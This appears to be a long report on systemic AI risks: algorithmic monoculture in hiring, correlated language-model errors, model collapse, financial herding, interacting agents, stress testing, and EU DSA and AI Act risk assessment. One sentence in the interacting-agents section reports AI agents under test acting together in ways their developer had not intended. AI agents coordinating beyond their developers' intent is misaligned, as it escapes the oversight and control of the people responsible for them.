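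Systems with no common supplier can still fail together if they were trained on similar data. This is a case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same errors.

### When the same people fail everywhere

Three employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. The table shows how many employers wrongly reject each person.

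| Wrongly rejected by | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| No employer | 512 people | 800 people |
| One employer | 384 | 0 |
| Two employers | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |

Each employer makes 200 mistakes in each column, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. But independent errors shut 0.8% of people out of all three jobs, while identical errors shut out 20%, 25 times as many.

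Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a measure of homogenisation:

homogenisation = observed share of people who fail everywhere ÷ product of the separate failure rates

In the example, the score is 0.20 ÷ 0.008 = 25. A score of 1 is what independent decisions would produce. The highest possible score falls as failure rates rise. For example, it is about 1.6 for three employers who each reject 80% of applicants. Assessors should therefore also report the share of people who fail everywhere.

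The same paper tested whether shared components raise homogenisation. Models trained on the same census or credit records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although the two groups' error rates were almost identical. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, were less homogeneous than classifiers trained from scratch, perhaps because CLIP's broader training kept them from learning the quirks of one small dataset. A shared component on the map is therefore a reason to measure how strongly failures are correlated, because its presence alone doesn't show this.

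### Four million job applications

The best evidence from a working system comes from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers were likely to reject those applications without human review.

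Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate, about 3% would have received none. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received none. The researchers' own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also below the observed rate for every number of applications.

The likely reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same data. In rare cases, two companies used the same model. But the records do not show who was qualified, and some people may have played badly for reasons relevant to every job.

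The researchers tested whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern by reanalysing an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker support than it appears, because the experiment's designers had made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, which could lead even unconnected employers to reject the same people.

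Researchers simulated whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere by running 939 people through 495 of the company's models. At least 52 models recommended each person. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers restricted people to positions linked to theirs by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections had been independent.

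Averages across employers can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the software recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants. American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and 10.6% of individual positions fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

### How a more accurate tool can lower total welfare

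Monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. The firms choose in random order. Each can use its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The paper defines welfare as the total value of the people hired.

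In an invented example, only one of three candidates would do the job well. A firm's own evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either fails to rank her first, she is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over choosing before and after the other firm.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
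|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The chance that either firm hires the good candidate then falls from 88%, when both used their own evaluators, to 85%.

The loss comes from the second firm's choice. If the first firm overlooks the good candidate, a second firm with its own evaluator picks her 70% of the time. A second firm using the shared ranking picks her only if the algorithm ranked her second, which happens half the time.

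In this example, both firms adopt the algorithm once its accuracy exceeds about 67%, but their joint result is worse than before until its accuracy reaches 76%. The danger is therefore greatest when a shared tool is only slightly better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of human accuracy under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate ranked first in either must be better on average than the candidate ranked second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival is less accurate.

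The theorem does not show how large the loss is in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes people more likely to fail everywhere, but gives more weight to the objection that a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones. The fresh look in the example is information that a single algorithm leaves out.

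### Whether different language models fail differently

Employers might hope to avoid monoculture by choosing different language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would work, using models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

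| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Companies that all upgrade to the best available models may therefore become more alike.

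The baseline in the last column is disputable, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative.

Two models can fail together more often than their accuracy suggests because some questions are harder than others. If half of all questions are hard, and each model answers every easy question correctly and half of the hard ones, each is wrong on 25% of questions. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 6.25% of them. If their errors are independent only within the hard questions, both are wrong on 12.5% of all questions.

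Allowing for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture. If every model in a test has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, but the correlation emerged as they added other developers' models. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into clusters that matched their origins, so they concluded that some monoculture was present.

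The right baseline depends on the assessor's purpose. The raw overlap is the right figure for counting the people every system fails, since a rejected applicant is no better off if her case was hard. The adjusted figure is more useful for deciding whether a different model would help.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received none. Some of the applicants the models excluded may have been poor matches, however.

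The results changed when each firm in the simulation could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. If all firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the few the model favoured had more offers to choose from. Firms hired the strongest applicants when they used the latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix, but for employers their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

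### Errors that return as training data

Feedback can make a small error grow or rare knowledge disappear. If 1% of a model's training articles are about a rare disease, and the model writes 100 articles that each have a 1% chance of being about it, there is a 37% chance that none will be. In that case, a second model trained only on those 100 articles would have no information about the disease, and neither would any model trained only on the second one's output.

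Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this process, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text its predecessor had generated. Quality fell from one generation to the next, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. The decline was much milder when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original articles.

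Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers normally add new data to old data instead of throwing the old data away. They compared the two practices in a simple statistical model:

error after n generations, replacing the data = n × initial error

error after n generations, keeping all the data ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × initial error

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the initial error if developers replace the data each time, and at most 1.55 times if they keep all of it. If they keep all the data, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the initial error, however many generations follow. Experiments with text, images and molecules gave similar results.

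Complete collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep their older human-written data. Keeping that data does not remove the errors already in it, and a model can still get worse on rare subjects while its average score improves. An assessor should ask what share of the data in each training round came from models, and compare successive versions of the model on rare subjects.

People can also pass errors from AI to one another and back again. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, modelled this loop with two equations, where distortion means distance from the truth:

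people's next distortion = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × people's distortion + μ × (1 − κ) × AI's distortion]

AI's next distortion = γ × AI's distortion + (1 − γ) × people's distortion

Here δ is the share of distortion that checking or forgetting removes, and μ is the share of information that people get from AI. The network multiplies distortion by α as people repeat it to one another, while filters remove a share κ of the AI's distortion before it reaches anyone. When the AI retrains, γ is the weight of its earlier data. Distortion can grow without limit if:

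(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] > 1

Bos and Bosi conclude that a society needs stronger filters as it relies more on AI. Their formula does not support this conclusion for a network that is stable without AI. The table gives the formula's left-hand side when checking removes 10% of distortion and there are no filters.

| Share of information from AI | Network with α = 1.05 | Network with α = 1.2 |
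|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.945 | 1.080 |
| 30% | 0.932 | 1.026 |
| 60% | 0.918 | 0.972 |

The first network stays below the threshold whatever the share of AI, so it needs no filters. In the second, AI makes an unstable network stable, because the network multiplies what people hear from one another by α but does not multiply the distortion they receive from AI. Replacing human talk with AI therefore reduces amplification.

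Other assumptions limit what the model can establish. In the model, the AI makes no new errors after the start and all distortion is a single quantity. The model is also an approximation that holds only near the truth, and it contains no data from a real network. It is mainly useful as a list of things to measure, such as how much of what people read comes from AI and how much of it they check.

### Finance

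Regulators have studied system-wide failure longest in finance. As Hacker and colleagues recount, research on the 1930s documented how local bank failures set off others. A crisis can also begin when many investors hold the same assets and try to sell them at once. This could become more common if investors use similar AI models.

Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same bond, and the market can absorb sales of $400 million a day without a sharp fall in price. Each fund's model recommends selling on 10% of trading days. If the models' recommendations are independent, five or more funds, enough to exceed the limit, will sell on the same day about once every two and a half years. If the funds all use one model, all ten will sell together on about 25 days a year. The fall in price could prompt further sales by models that use falling prices as a signal to sell.

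The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making the shock worse. It also warned that a weakness in widely used models could cause many lenders to misjudge the same risks.

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report examined how well the board's members could detect such problems, and found that most monitoring was at an early stage and that authorities lacked comparable data. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests.

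Research on whether AI models would behave alike in markets is early, and its findings are mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. This does not prove that the models share a defect, because a surprising event would mislead independent forecasters too. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, cites some evidence that language models behave more alike than people do when predicting prices.

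Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a laboratory trading experiment with language models in place of people. The models were less likely than people to copy other traders. This is reassuring about one cause of bubbles, but models that don't copy one another can still sell at the same time if they interpret the same news in the same way.

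| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Funds with similar strategies can suffer losses together | Observed, without modern AI | Several funds that traded by mathematical models lost heavily within days in August 2007 |
| Automated trading can deepen a fall within minutes | Observed, without modern AI | American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010 |
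| One technology supplier's fault can disrupt many financial firms | Observed | A fault at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 interrupted services at several British banks |
| Different language models make similar forecasting errors | Observed in tests | Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| AI models that trade alike cause a market crash | Feared | Neither of the two official reports from 2025 identified a case |

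How much regulators should worry about system-wide failure depends on how many decisions AI makes alone. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. These figures are now two years old, and they count every use equally regardless of how much money is involved, although a single autonomous trading system could matter more than a hundred tools that summarise documents.

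### Interacting agents

AI agents that respond to one another can cause a failure even if each does its job correctly. For example, 100,000 homes might have agents that charge a battery whenever electricity is cheapest. If all of them choose 2 a.m. and each draws 5 kilowatts, demand jumps by 500 megawatts, about the output of a large gas-fired power station.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores cases of this kind in electricity and social welfare. Its electricity scenario includes agents that rush to trade in the same direction and agents that keep prices high without explicit agreement. The scenarios help an assessor decide what to look for, but they are not records of real failures and provide little evidence of how likely a failure is.

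Some evidence comes from real systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted together in ways the company had not intended. Tests of single agents could miss such behaviour, just as they could miss conventions among models.

### Running a stress test

A stress test checks what the map and the correlations suggest. Its designers choose a shared component, make it fail in a specific way and record what happens to everyone who depends on it. They can do this in a simulation or, for some failures, in a supervised exercise with real staff.

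| Test | Procedure | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Switch off a shared model for three days | Share of decisions that stop, and time until staff or another system takes over |
| Silent error | Give every user of the model the same plausible mistake | Time until someone notices, and number of wrong decisions by then |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Give all the models data from a crisis unlike their training data | How many fail, and whether they fail in the same direction |
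| Feedback | Let outputs enter the next round of inputs several times | Whether errors shrink, level off or grow |

An outage is the easiest failure to notice and often the easiest to survive. A silent error can do more damage because work continues as normal. If 40 lenders use a model that wrongly rejects self-employed people, each lender may notice only a small fall in approvals, while the applicants move from one lender to the next without success. A test for such errors should therefore combine results from all the lenders.

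Backup plans also need to be tested together. Ten banks might each name the same second supplier, which has spare capacity for only three. Each plan would pass a separate review, but if all ten banks needed that supplier at once, seven would have no service.

The designers should decide beforehand which results would count as systemic. Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria: the scale of the damage, harm to a group or institution beyond the sum of individual losses, difficulty of reversal, and connections that let the failure spread unpredictably. In the lending example, one criterion might be that more than 5% of qualified applicants cannot borrow from any lender for a month.

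A stress test estimates the damage from a failure, but not how often failures happen. Past outages give a rough frequency for cloud services. No comparable record exists for silent errors in widely shared models, so a single figure for their yearly risk would be mostly guesswork. It is more honest to report the estimated damage with a range of assumed frequencies, such as once in five years and once in fifty.

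## Writing the risk assessment and choosing remedies

Audits, experiments and stress tests matter only if someone uses them to make a decision. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to do this in writing, and the AI Act requires the same of developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### What the two laws require

The DSA is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Four of its articles set out a yearly cycle for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

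1. Assess (Article 34). The company identifies and analyses systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service, including its algorithms. It does so every year, and also before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. Mitigate (Article 35). It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include testing and changing its recommender.
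3. Share data (Article 40). It gives regulators and eligible researchers the data they need to check its work.
4. Publish (Article 42). It releases the assessment, the measures and an outside auditor's report, but may remove confidential information.

Article 34 groups the risks into illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. It does not mention norms.

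The public sees these risk assessments late. The European Commission listed the first services in April 2023, and their assessments began to appear 19 months later, in late November 2024 (Albert, *DSA risk assessment reports*, 2024). The Commission added ChatGPT, with 159 million monthly users in the EU, on 31 August 2026. On the same timetable, its first public assessment would appear in spring 2028.

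The AI Act starts from the model instead of the service. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on those models. Article 51 determines which models are covered, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

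Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of these models to test them, including by simulated attack, and to assess and reduce risks at EU level. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can show compliance by following the Code of Practice or by other adequate means. An earlier section lists the four risks the Code names. Article 55 has no equivalent of the DSA's duty to publish.

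### Effects that fall between the laws

Under the DSA, a systemic risk is a serious harm connected with a very large service, while under the AI Act it is a harm that the most advanced models make possible or worse. Hacker and colleagues describe DSA risks as spreading sideways among users and AI Act risks as spreading downwards from a model to the products built on it.

Much depends on the word "specific" in the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings, which give different answers for a flattering assistant:

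- If only advanced models may pose that type of risk, flattery does not count, because older models flatter too.
- If advanced models must pose a markedly higher risk, flattery counts only if newer models do more harm with it.
- If the risk need only come from an ability that advanced models have, flattery could count even if older models are just as bad.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. The next table applies the second reading to effects from earlier sections. A court could interpret the wording differently.

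| Effect | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A feed makes users overestimate other people's hostility | Covered if it harms civic discourse | Not covered, because a feed's recommender is not a general-purpose model |
| An assistant's flattery makes people less willing to apologise | Covered only if the service is on the Commission's list and the effect seriously harms well-being | Covered only if advanced models make it markedly worse |
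| Writing suggestions make people's language more alike | Not among the listed harms | Not among the Code's four named risks |
| An owner slants an assistant's political answers | Covered if the service is listed and the slant affects elections or public debate | Covered only if it amounts to harmful manipulation |
| Many lenders' models reject the same people | Not covered, because lenders are not platforms | Each developer assesses its own models, so nobody has to measure the overlap |
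| A few companies come to own the main assistants | Left to competition law | Left to competition law |

Gradual changes in norms are the hardest to classify, because each user's share of the harm is small and neither law lists the collective effect. An assessor who finds such a change has to connect it to a listed harm, for example by showing that people stop discussing politics because they expect insults.

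Under a recital of the AI Act, a passage that guides interpretation, a model built into a listed platform is presumed to meet the Act's risk duties if the platform has met the DSA's, unless significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if the company assesses the model and the platform together. In their example, Grok made sexual images of people without their consent, and X spread them.

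### Enforcement and data access at the end of 2026

The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines), updated on 6 November 2026, shows three fines under the DSA totalling €870 million. The table also includes the open cases closest to this subject and a December finding against Meta.

| Company | Date | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
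| X | December 2025 | €120 million fine | Misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million fine | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million fine | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the same risk |
| X | January 2026 | Investigation opened | Grok and X's recommender systems |
| TikTok | February and November 2026 | Preliminary findings | Addictive design, and a feed that draws users into "rabbit holes" |
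| Meta | December 2026 | Preliminary findings | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram |

None of the fines concerns norms, political influence or the effect of a ranking on opinions, although the investigation of X comes closest to these subjects. The earlier X decision is relevant to owners' influence because the Commission addressed it to Elon Musk personally as well as to three of his companies. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains that the Commission treated Musk and the companies as a single provider under his control.

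The AliExpress and Temu cases show that the Commission expects a company to measure whether its safeguards work, and keep working as the service grows, rather than just list them. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million*, AliExpress had not assessed how many staff it needed to review suspect products, how its advertising helped such products spread, or how well its systems kept them from reappearing. The company apparently intends to appeal. In November the Commission also provisionally found Temu's measures inadequate. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that inspections and human moderation had not kept pace with the number of products on sale.

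Progress on researchers' access is slower. The Commission fined X partly for restricting researchers' access to public data, and X has since agreed to the plan described in the opening section. In October 2025 the Commission also made preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list showed no final decision on those findings.

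To get access to non-public data, researchers have to show that their project would help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or assess a measure meant to address one. An application to study perceived norms should therefore state which of the harms listed in the DSA the study concerns. AlgorithmWatch complained in *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) that outside researchers have much less information than the other parties when choosing which risks to study. Published risk assessments reduce this gap only if they show what the company did and did not test.

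### What the Commission faulted in TikTok's assessment

The Commission has criticised TikTok's risk assessment twice. In February 2026 it provisionally found that the assessment did not adequately address how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users' health, as Computer Weekly reports in *European Commission*. In November it found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its main feed, "For You", could draw people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

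The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that someone who repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos receives more of them, because the software treats both actions as signs of interest. TikTok has a "not interested" button and measures to vary the feed, but the Commission believes that neither does enough, partly because viewing time counts for more than the button. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

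TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's argument mainly concerns the objective and the output, the first two links of the chain. Its public notices contain no estimate of how much a longer run of such videos worsens anyone's health. The DSA does not require that proof before a company must assess a risk, but an estimate would help determine whether a measure as broad as switching off viewing time is proportionate.

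TikTok could have tested its "not interested" button cheaply with two sets of artificial accounts. Both sets would watch body-image videos to the end, and one would also press the button after each video. If such videos then made up 30% of the feeds of accounts that didn't press the button and 27% of the feeds of those that did, the button would barely work. A randomised trial of a stronger button could then test whether real users felt better. Reporting both results in the risk assessment would let readers judge the safeguard.

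### A worked assessment

Suppose a social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU wants to double the weight of replies to encourage conversation. All figures in this one-page assessment are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Three months on the new ranking makes users rate supporters of the party they like least lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than three months on the current ranking |
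| Mechanism | People reply to posts that anger them, so the software shows more of those posts, and authors may learn to write them |
| Audit result | In paired feeds from 2,000 users, hostile posts rise from 8% to 10%. People checked a sample of the labels in both feeds |
| Experimental estimate | With 20,000 users in each group, ratings fall by 0.6 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.0) |
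| Perceived norm | Users' average guess at how many others approve of insults rises by 1.5 percentage points (1.0 to 2.0) |
| Benefit | Friends reply to one another 6% more often |
| Population uncertainty | Users' friends and most authors kept the old ranking. If a full launch tripled the effect, ratings would fall by 1.8 degrees (0.6 to 3.0) |
| Decision rule, fixed beforehand | Launch only if the evidence rules out a fall of more than 1 degree once everyone has the new ranking |
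| Decision | Do not launch. Test the change in whole communities or abandon it |
| Monitoring after any launch | Keep some communities on the old ranking for a year, repeat the audit monthly and the survey quarterly, and restore the old weight if ratings fall by more than 1 degree |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the sample size gives the interval a margin of error of 1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.4 degrees.

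The individual trial just meets the 1-degree limit, but the company cannot assume the effect would stay the same after a full launch. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have larger effects if platforms adopted them than they had in the trial, and harmful effects could grow too. Nobody has measured by how much, so the factor of three is an assumption, and the company should say so in the assessment.

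Many companies would launch a change unless a trial showed significant harm. This decision rule rewards small trials, which are less likely to detect harm. With 200 users in each group, the same estimate would have an interval from a fall of 4.5 degrees to a rise of 3.3, and the company could truthfully report no significant effect. If it instead had to rule out a stated harm before launching, it would have a reason to run a large trial.

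The community test also has to be large. With the 200 communities in the earlier example, the margin of error would be about 0.8 degrees. The change would pass only if the estimated fall were less than about 0.2 degrees, so the company might need more communities.

The limit is a value judgement. For scale, one degree is more than the average yearly fall in Americans' warmth towards the other party, but someone who cares more about friends' conversations could defend a looser limit. The assessment should name the person who chose the limit and give their reason. It should also be ready before the launch, although the company could argue that Article 34 doesn't require this because a new weight is not a "function" with a "critical impact".

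### Choosing a remedy

A remedy should target the link in the causal chain where the evidence shows a fault. If the audit finds that a new weight brings in hostile posts, the direct remedy is to change that weight, but if people see hostility because of whom they follow, changing the weight will do much less.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Evidence | Main cost | Who decides which values count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
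| Change the objective | Objective | Facebook's researchers saw less misinformation after it stopped counting angry reactions | Possible loss of engagement | The company, unless a regulator intervenes |
| Bridging-based ranking | Output | Small fall in polarisation in one large trial of related designs | Slightly worse reported experience | Whoever defines the divide and labels the posts |
| User-set values | Output | Users can recognise the result; long-term effects unknown | Effort, and possible loss of engagement | The user, from a menu someone else wrote |
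| Chronological option | Output | Less incivility but more untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram, with no measurable change in attitudes | Less use of the platform, and more space for frequent posters | The user |
| Supplier diversity | Population | Independent errors shut far fewer people out everywhere | Higher prices or less accurate models | The buyer or its regulator |
| Limits on automated action | Output and population | Bans on cheating reduced dishonest compliance but usually did not end it | Delay and staff time | The organisation or the legislature |
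| Outside audit | Any link, by finding faults | Outside groups supplied evidence for the X decision | Fees and access to data | The auditor's standards, or the law |

No remedy in the table acts directly on how people respond to what they see. Labels and warnings are meant to change those responses, but the experiments on flattering assistants and slanted writing suggestions give little reason to rely on them.

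A simple form of bridging-based ranking scores each post by its approval in whichever of two opposing groups likes it less. Suppose 90% of the left and 20% of the right approve of Post A, and 50% of each approve of Post B. Post A ranks higher on average approval, by 55% to 50%, but Post B ranks higher on the bridging score, by 50% to 20%. The ranking criterion is explicit but still biased. A campaign for an unpopular minority may have little support on either side at first, and this ranking would hide it.

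User-set ranking leaves more of the choice to each person. In the system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built, users choose which of the 19 basic values described earlier they want more or less of. In outline:

score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 2 and achievement a weight of −1. The strengths are invented.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Novelty | Score | Score if novelty also has a weight of 2 |
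|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour cooks for a sick family | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A runner breaks a record for charity | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

With two values set, the first post scores clearly higher. With three, the scores are almost equal, and the user would find it hard to see why one post ranks above the other. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar pattern in blind tests. Participants could tell their own value-ranked feed from X's, but less reliably as they set more values. This decline eventually levelled off. A company that offers this control should therefore start with a few settings.

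A fixed policy cannot cover everything users want. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so that they could discuss it with them. But users can also choose a feed that favors their side or excludes news, and whoever sets the options and labels the posts still has influence. A platform or government could also use the same method to impose its values on everyone.

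User controls also help only the people who use them. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, such as a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues' sample of X users suggests that most people keep the default, so an assessment should justify the default even when users have other options.

Supplier diversity and limits on automated action suit assistants and agents better than feeds. Before paying for a second supplier, an organisation should test both models on its own past decisions to check that they fail on different cases. Limits on automated action should sit outside the model where possible. For example, a bank's payment system can refuse any transfer above €10,000 that a clerk has not approved, whatever an agent requests.

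But human approval can become a formality. In the X case, the Commission calculated that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status, which it considered too little to verify an applicant's identity. An organisation that relies on human review should record how often reviewers overrule the machine, and occasionally insert known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

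### Objections to regulating these risks

Some critics fear that governments will use systemic risk as a pretext to suppress speech. "Civic discourse" is a broad term, and a government that can demand "mitigation" may press a company to hide lawful opinions without ordering it to. Griffin's *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* treats risk management under the DSA as an arena of political power. Hacker and colleagues cite similar doubts about who gains political discretion from the vague wording, and how much.

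Defenders can point out that the fines so far concern misleading design, missing data and illegal products, and that none punishes a viewpoint. That is a good defence of the Commission's record, but a later Commission might act differently. The TikTok case also comes closer to judging content, because someone has to decide which video topics, such as sadness, are a risk. Measures that ignore the topic, such as giving more weight to a user's "not interested" clicks than to viewing time, leave officials less room to choose among opinions. Public decisions and access to the courts provide further protection.

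The Commission weakened this defence by refusing to publish its decision against X. A US House committee released it instead in January 2026. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, argues that early publication would have helped rebut the censorship charge. He reports that the Commission cited companies' commercial interests and feared that publication would make them less willing to cooperate.

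Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, because competitors could copy a recommender and spammers could exploit its exact rules. Yet X has published its working weights, so disclosure is at least possible. A company that fears abuse can publish the recommender's objective, test methods and results, and show the remaining details to regulators and auditors under a duty of confidentiality. When it removes a passage from a public assessment, it should state what kind of information is missing, so that readers don't mistake a test it left out for one it never ran.

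Another objection is that companies will produce documents and change nothing. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, drew on the platforms' own data for its first overview of systemic risks. It judged their management of the risks generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, criticised the overview as largely descriptive and short of the law's risk-based approach. The yearly audits have a weakness too, because each platform chooses and pays its auditor.

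The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called the first 19 published assessments an important step towards accountability, since major platforms had never before reported on such risks in this way. The fines against Temu and AliExpress show that a poor assessment can be expensive, but a fine does not prove that the company's next assessment influenced any decision. A regulator can check by asking each company for the last three changes that its assessment delayed, altered or stopped, along with the test results and the name of the person who made each decision. If a company launched hundreds of changes in a year and cannot name one that its assessment affected, it probably wrote the assessment after making its decisions.
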